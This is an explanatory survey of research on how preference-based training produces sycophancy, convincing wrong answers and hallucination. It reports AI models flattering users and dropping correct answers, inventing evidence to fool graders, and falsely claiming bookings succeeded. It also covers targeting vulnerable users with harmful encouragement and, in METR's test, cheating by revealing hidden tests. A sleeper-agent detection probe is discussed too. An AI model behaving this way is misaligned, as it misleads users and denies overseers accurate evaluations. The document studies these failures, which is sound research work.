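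Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured which features graders had rewarded in a real dataset. The researchers, who were at Anthropic, took 15,000 comparisons from the company's data on helpfulness and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful or less assertive. They then fitted the formula

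P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. Each α measures how much its feature counts. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in reward written as a sum of visible features. It predicted 71.3% of the choices in data it had not been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

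Answers that matched the user's beliefs and preferences were more likely to win, and this was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthful answers were also more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, but with a penalty weight of 0.1, even a 56% preference would multiply the odds of an answer by 11.

### Sycophancy

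Sycophancy means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a mistaken belief. It is the best-documented bias of models trained on human preferences because researchers can measure it easily. They ask a model the same question twice, changing only what the user seems to think, and see whether the answer changes.

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five praised an argument, poem or mathematical solution more when the user claimed to like it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. The drop was largest for Meta's Llama 2 and smallest for GPT-4.

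The assistants also gave up correct answers. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, but when the user doubted this and asked whether it was sure, it apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged like this. In another test, users credited famous poems to the wrong poets. The assistants often repeated the error in their analysis, although they could name the right poet when asked directly. If a correct answer to a direct question shows what a model represents as true, these analyses were dishonest as well as untruthful.

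To find out whether the reward was responsible, the researchers tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and prepared several replies to a user who believed each one. One reply agreed convincingly with the user, another said only that the user was wrong, and a third also explained why. The reward model scored the agreeing reply above the plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction with an explanation highest, but for the hardest misconceptions it preferred the agreeing reply 45% of the time.

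Crowd workers did not reliably prefer the truth either. Five of them judged each pair without internet access, and they chose the explained correction less often as the misconceptions became harder. They did not hold the false beliefs themselves, so they chose the false replies because the arguments convinced them, not because they wanted to hear their own opinion repeated. The researchers had selected the agreeing replies for persuasiveness from 4,096 attempts, so ordinary sycophantic answers would probably win less often.

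Optimising for this reward had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to flatter users' work and repeat their mistakes about poems. But it was already sycophantic beforehand, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. When the researchers used the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an older model, some kinds of sycophancy decreased. These results suggest that the reward penalised sycophancy too weakly to remove it and sometimes encouraged it.

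A clearer case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy.

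The episode fits the formulas well. Users often rate answers that bear on their own opinions, unlike the crowd workers in Sharma's experiment, so a reward built on users' ratings is likely to favour agreement more strongly. The trial with users could not reveal the problem because it measured much the same approval as the new reward. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone.

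*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three public comparison datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied, and the datasets differed. The preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right. Since agreeing with a correct claim is not a fault, earlier counts that ignored validity may have made preference data look worse than it is. Still, a reward model that learns to favor agreement from cases where the user was right may also favor it where the user is wrong.

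In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why sycophancy persists. They treat the AI as an agent that chooses the best action according to its own model of the world. If that model can't separate approval from accuracy, the agent takes the approval it gets for agreeing with users as evidence that agreeing is accurate, so it keeps agreeing. They conclude that larger rewards for the truth may not help unless the agent's model of the world changes. This conclusion depends on describing a language model as an agent that learns about its environment. In the standard formula for RLHF, the language model needs no beliefs about approval, and any change in the reward shifts its answers gradually.

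Current models correct users, though often unclearly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in five languages. The prompts mentioned a false statement in passing, for example in a student's request for search terms or a professor's request for papers. The models objected in some way in 65.3% of their replies and let the error pass in the rest. They objected more often when asked directly whether the same statement was true, and less often when the user attributed it to a textbook rather than to a friend.

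Even when the models objected, fewer than half of their replies typically said outright that the statement was wrong. Of all replies to these requests, 29.4% mixed an objection with praise or confirmation, often with the praise first. An experiment with 300 people suggests that such replies may leave the misconception in place. A test that only records whether the model objected would count these replies as successes. The study measured finished models, so it can't show which step of training caused this.

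### Correcting the reward

Attempts to remove a known bias from the reward have only partly worked so far. The 2024 study of direct methods added a length correction to the training objective. This changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the original model, but quality still fell when training went on too long, and the correction may have made the decline worse. The model may have found other features to exploit once length no longer increased the reward.

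Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler correction for sycophancy. Before the reward model scored a conversation, they added an opening in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The same reward model then selected less sycophantic answers, so it had learned something about truth that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

They also measured how much room for improvement remained. They had a model write 4,096 replies meant to be sycophantic for each misconception and used different reward models to pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the original reward model still picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred truthful replies would have picked a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the replies was truthful in those cases. So for about half of these misconceptions, the model had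 written a truthful reply but the reward model did not pick it. The correction with the added opening did better than the original reward, but still much worse than the ideal judge.

Another approach is to change the comparisons. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) trained a reward model on comparisons about facts, in which the better answer depended on whether the language model knew the fact. If it did not, an expression of uncertainty could win. The researchers mixed in an equal amount of general data so that the reward model would still work on other tasks. The reward model quickly learned to judge answers to both known and unknown questions, perhaps because it had started from a language model that already contained signs of what it knew. Training with this reward raised the TruthfulQA score of Qwen-chat-14B, an open model from Alibaba, from 43.7% to 49.1%.

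Kang and colleagues trained a reward model on Llama's own answers, and it also made Llama's biographies more accurate. In both cases, the researchers could label answers without relying on whether they seemed right to a hurried reader, because the questions were about facts that had already been recorded.

A developer can also add a second reward for a specific behaviour. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave another copy of the model a written rubric, had it classify answers to sensitive requests, for example as a proper refusal or an evasive one, and used the classification as an extra reward. This and other safety measures helped reduce GPT-4's responses to forbidden requests by 82% compared with GPT-3.5. A rubric alone would not give the same control over false statements, because the text of an answer shows whether it is a refusal but not whether a court case it cites exists.

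Sharma and colleagues suggest helping graders judge better or combining the preferences of more people, though combining preferences has the same limits as a majority vote. Larger reward models, more data, frequent retraining and stopping training before over-optimisation sets in all bring the reward closer to the graders' verdicts, but they don't correct a verdict that most graders got wrong.

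## Testing whether a model became more accurate or only more convincing

People may approve more of a model's answers after training because more of the answers are right, or because graders accept more of the wrong ones. We can't tell which happened from approval alone, just as we can't from the error rate that an automatic grader reports. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and graders accept 80% of the correct answers and 41% of the wrong ones. They approve 60.5% of all answers. If training raises the share of wrong answers they accept to 65% and changes nothing else, approval rises to 72.5%. Approval would rise by the same amount if graders still accepted 41% of wrong answers but accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

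### Designing the comparison

To tell these cases apart, a developer asks the model the same questions before and after training, choosing ones that were not part of the training. Experts with no time limit decide which answers are correct, and their decisions serve as gold labels. Other people then judge the answers under a normal time limit. They should not know which version of the model wrote an answer, because they might trust the newer one more. Each person should also see a question only once, since checking the first answer would help them judge the second.

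The false positive rates can still mislead if the two versions fail on different questions. Suppose a test has 50 questions whose answers are easy to check and 50 whose answers are hard to check. Graders accept 20% of wrong answers to the easy ones and 60% of wrong answers to the hard ones. Before training, the model gets 40 of each wrong, so graders accept 32 of its 80 errors, or 40%. After training, it still gets the same 40 hard ones wrong but only 10 of the easy ones. Graders now accept 26 of its 50 errors, or 52%.

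The false positive rate has risen by 12 points, although no error has become more convincing and graders accept fewer errors in total. The developer can avoid this problem by comparing false positive rates only on the questions that both versions get wrong. In the example, the rate on those 50 questions is 52% for both versions.

These rates are uncertain because they depend on a limited number of wrong answers. If graders judge *n* wrong answers from each version, and all the verdicts are independent, the 95% margin of error on a change in the false positive rate from *f*₁ to *f*₂ is about

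1.96 × √(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁)/*n* + *f*₂(1 − *f*₂)/*n*)

With 100 wrong answers per version, a measured rise from 41% to 65% means the true rise is plausibly between about 11 and 37 points. The real range may be wider because verdicts are rarely independent. Each grader judges many answers, so one careless grader can affect many verdicts. Smaller rises require more answers to detect. Distinguishing a measured rise from 41% to 51% from chance would take about 190 wrong answers per version, or 63 hours of grading in total at ten minutes per answer.

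### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran this kind of test with about 150 hours of human evaluation. They presented the work at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2025.

The researchers used two tasks that already had a reliable way to tell whether an answer was correct. In the reading task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The correct answer came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. The wrong answer was the one that had tempted the most people. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem, an average of 34 tests.

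Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned small open models on example answers, using Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming. They then trained them with three different rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments in an earlier experiment on debate.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.
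- For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

The researchers chose the programming rule because they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, graders wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the rule imitated how they worked. The rule correlated with graders' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two graders' verdicts did with each other (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

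Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers to the reading questions. They had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew which version of the model had produced an answer. They rated their confidence that each answer was correct at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval.

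The researchers sampled 250 questions for each comparison. About 100 were questions that both versions got wrong, and these provided the false positive rates.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Graders' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

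Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training with the task-specific reward, graders were wrong about 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance. The researchers counted a rating of 50% as a rejection, so some of these errors came from graders who were unsure about a correct answer.

With about 100 wrong answers per version, the margin of error on each rise in the false positive rate is about 13 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rises, but their sizes are uncertain, and the one in programming could be as small as five points. Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few gullible graders were responsible. The error rate rose for 71% of graders with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. With only ten programmers, the programming result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

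The graders were also no less careful with the trained models' answers. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions. Programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs, compared with 540 on the earlier model's, and wrote slightly more tests.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for being correct instead of seeming correct. Accuracy rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than with the original rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong answers more convincing.

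### How the wrong answers persuaded people

In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but graders often recognised the earlier version's evidence as nonsensical or irrelevant. One question asked what would happen if funds went to open-access journals, which are free to read. The trained version wrongly answered that publishers would receive more money, and invented statistics about economic benefits to support this. A grader agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

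The earlier model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which exposed the mistake. After training, the model's arguments kept to one answer, and their errors of cause and effect were harder to notice. Some used real quotations that did not support the conclusion.

In programming, graders checked each program with three to five tests they wrote themselves. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of these tests, while the earlier model's usually failed the first one. The trained model had never received the graders' tests, but its training had rewarded it for passing similar ones. In one case, the grader caught the error in the earlier model's program, which passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but missed the error in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

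Part of the reason was that the trained model's code was harder to read. Its wrong programs had more complicated structures and fewer helper functions, the short named pieces that programmers divide their code into. Graders who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that graders looked for first, such as code that would crash on an unusual input.

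This can happen without the model intending to mislead anyone, because training makes any feature of an answer more common if it earns rewards. The researchers tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, at detecting flawed code from a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code when a trigger appeared. The researchers' improved version did little better than guessing on the programs in their own study. A method that detects planted deception may therefore miss errors that arise in ordinary training, perhaps because the model does not internally represent them as errors.

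### Faults in the training

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll wanted to build on the experiment but found problems when they examined and reran its code. They accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, but argue that the experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF leads models to do so.

The reward models in the reading task received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story. They could therefore judge how plausible an argument sounded, but not whether it was true. The task-specific reward model was also trained without the stories. The main text of the paper doesn't mention this, but a table in the appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them.

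The language model usually lacked the necessary information too. The code cut each story to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When Fluri, Chandna and Carroll had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set did not contain enough information to determine the right answer. GPT-4o was a reasonable judge, since it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when given the full stories. A model in this position has to guess on most questions, and can then raise its reward only by defending the guess well.

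The model's answers fit this explanation. Before reinforcement learning, it chose the second option 88.5% of the time. In the reruns, it learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

In the programming task, the experiment's code shortened roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder to read. The critics did not rerun this task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect found in it.

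They reran the reading task with the general reward model. Using the original code, they reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that can take longer inputs. They also had the language model reason before answering, and used a new prompt that told the reward model which quotations matched the story exactly. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to 50%.

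Besides repairing the faults, these changes marked the false quotations, which exposed one of the main tactics that had fooled the graders, and introduced a newer model that was probably better at reading. To separate the causes of the improvement, the critics kept the new model and prompts but took the story away from the reward model and shortened it again for the language model. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so access to the full story explained most of the improvement.

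But in the rerun, accuracy also no longer fell as the reward rose, even though the information was missing again. The critics conclude that the original result is fragile because it depended on the older model or its prompts. That conclusion holds for the fall in accuracy, which was only about two points. But a model can also become more convincing while its accuracy stays the same, and the rerun could not test this because it had no human graders.

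### The reply and what remains

The original researchers replied that they had left out the story on purpose. Real graders with little time cannot check every claim against a long article, so withholding the article from the reward model imitates their situation. Earlier debate experiments had also withheld the text from judges. The critics answer that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations or a second AI arguing the opposite case.

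The authors defended the shortened inputs by saying that popular training software commonly shortens text and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They also defended calling the effect unintended, saying that they had chosen flawed rewards but had not prompted the model to deceive people, given it deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They acknowledged that the line between intended and unintended effects is debatable.

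The reply gives a better justification for leaving out the story than for shortening the stories. A hurried grader may well be unable to check an argument against its source, but a developer who wanted accurate answers would not knowingly hide the source from the model. The critics are right that the size of the effect on the reading task is weak evidence about well-run RLHF, and their rerun shows that a model with the relevant information can learn to answer correctly.

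However, the critique does not undermine the measurements of human judgement. The graders had the passage, unlike the reward models, and still accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. So training on a reward computed without the passage can teach a model to write wrong answers that fool people who have it, at least when they have only three minutes to check.

The paper doesn't specify whether the experiment that rewarded correctness used the same shortened stories. If it did, the model could become somewhat more accurate without the full text, and the missing text would not fully explain why accuracy failed to improve under the other rewards.

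Real training may not always meet these conditions. In a reading test, the developer has the story and can easily give it to the reward model if it was left out. This is harder for open questions, such as the lawyer's request for a court case, because the developer may not know which sources the reward model needs.

The critique weakens the programming result less, but that result is less direct evidence about RLHF. The experiment's reward was a fixed rule that imitated graders, not a model trained on their verdicts. The researchers built the graders' blind spots into the rule, so the experiment shows what can happen when a reward shares those blind spots.

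### Training on users' ratings

The incentive to mislead may be stronger when developers train on ratings from the people who use a model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one setting, the model acted as a booking assistant whose tool returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned it. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In other cases it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. In conversations about personal problems, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted approval.

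The researchers then changed the simulated users in these personal conversations so that only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful answers, while treating the other 98% appropriately. An average score can hide this behaviour. A test with 100 randomly chosen users includes only two of the vulnerable ones on average, and has a 13% chance of including none.

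Standard tests missed much of the harm. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and the differences disappeared when 2% of users were vulnerable. When the researchers mixed safety examples into the training data, the models did better on these tests but remained harmful in the training conversations, even when safety examples made up to 75% of the data.

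Filtering out training conversations that GPT-4o-mini considered harmful had mixed results. The booking assistant stopped falsely claiming success but learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. The filter changed which errors remained, much as human review does.

The study used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour in some situations. They argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real users would respond this way. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update makes this more plausible. A model has fewer opportunities for such targeting with paid graders, because it usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer and can learn only what works on graders in general.

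### Later experiments

A later experiment with real people supports the idea that the problem is the reward's lack of information. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that had a table of each product's features. The shoppers, played by a larger language model during training, could see only the prices and had to ask the assistant about everything else.

One assistant learned from ratings that the simulated shoppers gave right after the conversation, and another learned from ratings they gave after finding out whether the product they bought met their requirements. The researchers then had 200 people use one assistant or the other and rate it from one to five, before and after learning how their purchase turned out.

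| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A shopper's benefit was −1 if they bought a product that did not meet the requirement and zero if they bought nothing. If the product was suitable, the benefit was higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. The two assistants received almost the same immediate ratings, but people who used the first would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

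The assistants had the product tables, so missing information cannot explain this result, though it might explain that of the reading experiment. But Liang and colleagues compared two trained models, so their human study does not show how people would have rated the model before training. The ratings used in training also came from a simulation, so the study does not measure the effect of training a model on human graders' verdicts.

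*Machine Bullshit* compares Llama 3 8B before and after training. When the product table did not specify a feature the shopper wanted, the original model claimed that the cheapest product had it 20.9% of the time. After training on immediate satisfaction, it did so 84.5% of the time. When the table showed that the feature was absent, the rate of false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. A language model classified the claims. The study reused models from the same project, so it is not an independent replication.

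Evidence from programming is less worrying. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, announced the design and main analyses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. The experiment trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 programming tasks. One copy earned rewards by passing each task's original tests, about three per task, while the other had to pass a separate set of about 105 per task.

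The weaker tests rewarded wrong programs and overstated the model's success by 8.4 percentage points, but the share of wrong programs among those rewarded did not grow over 400 training steps. Both copies improved, and on new tasks the copy trained with the stronger tests did only 0.2 points better. The study's statistical analysis found that a gap of more than 0.75 points was unlikely. The model had already produced the same wrong outputs before training, so the weak tests seem to have rewarded existing errors without teaching new ones.

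This suggests that an imperfect reward does not always make a model worse. It does not contradict the rise in graders' false positives that Wen and colleagues measured, because Zhang used no human graders and so could not show whether the remaining errors had become more convincing. The two studies also used different tests, and larger models, or models trained for longer, might exploit them in ways this model did not.

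### When passing a test is not success

A test of a leading model shows how much the definition of success can matter, even without human graders. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it.

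METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a method the task did not allow. In some runs, the model included code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The automatic scorer could record such runs as successes, although the model had not solved the task as intended.

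The estimate depended mostly on how METR counted these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each rule has a drawback. Counting a run as a failure because the model cheated can underestimate its ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the run as a success treats finding the answer as the same as working it out. Leaving the run out removes the information about that task, and METR had no data left for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate.

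The standard result put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

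OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR was somewhat reassured that the model cheated openly, because this made the problem easier to find. If a later model showed much less cheating, METR would want to know whether it had stopped cheating or become better at hiding it, and METR says an ordinary pre-release test cannot determine which.

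## Rewarding checked answers and admissions of ignorance

A checker's score doesn't depend on how convincing an answer sounds. If a program compares the last line of a solution with the correct number, a fluent wrong solution gets the same score as a clumsy wrong one, so training on these scores gives a model no reason to hide mistakes from readers. Models can still cheat a checker, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. Most checkers also give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, which is a problem even when models don't cheat.

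Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, illustrates the effect on training. The model answers each question several times, the checker scores every attempt, and training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more probable. Suppose a model attempts a hard question eight times. One lucky guess earns 1 point, while five wrong guesses and two admissions that it doesn't know earn nothing. The average is 1/8, so the lucky guess is 7/8 above it and the other seven attempts are 1/8 below it. Training therefore reinforces only the lucky guess and discourages each admission as much as each wrong guess.

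### When guessing pays

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, and the model's answer has probability *p* of being right. The expected score for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = p(1 + c) − c

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

With no penalty, the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 3 raises it to 75%. The table shows the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence, assuming the model is well calibrated.

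| Penalty c | Threshold | 20% confident | 60% confident | 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a pattern-recognition program should decline to classify something. A developer can get the same threshold without negative scores by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and c/(1 + c) for abstaining. If abstaining scores 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

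If wrong answers carry no penalty, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Kalai and colleagues give a short proof. At least one possible answer is correct, so the probabilities that each answer is correct add up to at least one, and at least one of them must be above zero. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining scores zero.

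They also show how this can distort a comparison between real models. They ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, then again with an instruction to make a best guess.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

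Under ordinary instructions, o4-mini ranked above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. The instruction to guess reversed this ranking. GPT-5-mini gained about six right answers per hundred questions and about 56 wrong ones, so only around 9% of its extra guesses were right. By the rule above, such guesses are worth making only if a wrong answer does less than about a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good.

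### Why better training has not removed the guessing

Kalai and colleagues use this rule in the second half of their argument. The first half sets a lower limit on a pretrained model's errors, based on the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. They also prove that this limit could hardly be higher, because in their simplified setting an efficient method can build a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above that share.

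Errors can also arise when there is a pattern to learn but the model is too simple to represent it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". In both sentences, the model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it gives "her" and "his" the same probabilities each time and will be wrong at least half the time. Current models have a milder version of this weakness. They process text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, which makes letters hard to count. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered two or three each time.

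Later training removes some of these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that it would remove more if developers didn't choose data, methods and models by their scores on tests that reward guessing. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that might give any credit for "I don't know". Even under WildBench's marking scheme, a reply that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair reply containing factual errors should get 5 or 6. They think a separate hallucination test can't do much to discourage guessing, because a developer who reduced it would lose points on all the other tests.

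They therefore propose changing the main tests to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. They call such a question an open rubric. A model could then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

To test the idea, the researchers gave four leading models of late 2025 a simple way to reduce hallucinations. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. For the net scores in the table, each question included a note that a wrong answer would lose one point.

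| Model | Accuracy, ordinary question | With agreement check | Net score, rule stated | With agreement check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 14 | 17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check for all four models, but one who looked at net scores would have adopted it. Stating the rule without the check also helped, raising Grok 4's net score from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18.

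### Objections to the proposal

The experiment shows which fix would score better on a test, but not whether right-or-wrong scoring made these models guess in the first place, because the researchers didn't train any models under different scoring rules. It is plausible that benchmarks influence training in this way, but training experiments are needed to show it.

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer doesn't ensure that a model can adjust to it. When the penalty was 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the agreement check, so each would have done better by declining every question. They generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. To follow the rule, a model must be able to tell an answer with an 80% chance of being right from one with a 60% chance.

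Some false answers aren't guesses. When Hu and colleagues tested models on pairs of similar scientists, the models often had the facts they needed but followed a stronger association instead. A penalty for false answers would make a model abstain in such cases only if it were less confident when it was wrong, and the results don't show that it is.

Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be, so a model that behaves well when a question states the penalty might still guess in ordinary use. They add that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining leaves no place for "I would guess", which can be the most useful reply. Their case against accuracy as the only measure still holds. In OpenAI's summary of the paper, they point out that some questions have no answer that anyone could find, so a model can't avoid all false answers just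 by becoming more accurate.

### When rewarding correctness raises false output

The case that drew the most attention was OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025. OpenAI trained both with extensive reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their system card reported hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini on PersonQA, OpenAI's test of questions about public figures, compared with 16% for the older o1. But o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1, 59% against 47%, and OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims overall. The comparison can't show whether the reward caused the higher hallucination rates, because the models differed in many other ways.

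*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of training more directly and found, according to Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) in *Honesty Is a Race*, that reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse mathematics problems that have no answer. If every problem in training has an answer, refusing never earns a reward. Adding unanswerable problems and rewarding refusal only on those restored the refusals. This teaches a model to notice when a problem lacks information, but not necessarily when the model itself lacks the knowledge to solve an ordinary problem.

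A reward for the final answer can also reinforce false statements in the reasoning that leads to it. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, studied small models that write out their reasoning before answering a question about a supplied passage. They call a statement faithful if the passage supports it. Before any extra training, 67% of one model's answers on a set of news questions were faithful, but only 6% of its chains of reasoning were faithful in every sentence. Many sentences in the chains had little to do with the answer. In 39% of the chains, all the steps that mattered most were faithful.

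Nie and colleagues trained three models with GRPO, rewarding only a correct final answer. They compared this with their own method, which also rewards or penalises each sentence of the reasoning. The figures below are averages over five sets of questions, and accuracy measures how much an answer overlaps with the reference answer.

| Model | Measure | Before | Correct answers rewarded | Sentences rewarded too |
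|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Faithful answers | 90.1% | 81.8% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy | 69.3 | 69.9 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Faithful answers | 81.3% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy | 60.2 | 63.7 | 65.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Faithful answers | 66.2% | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Accuracy | 44.9 | 38.7 | 62.3 |

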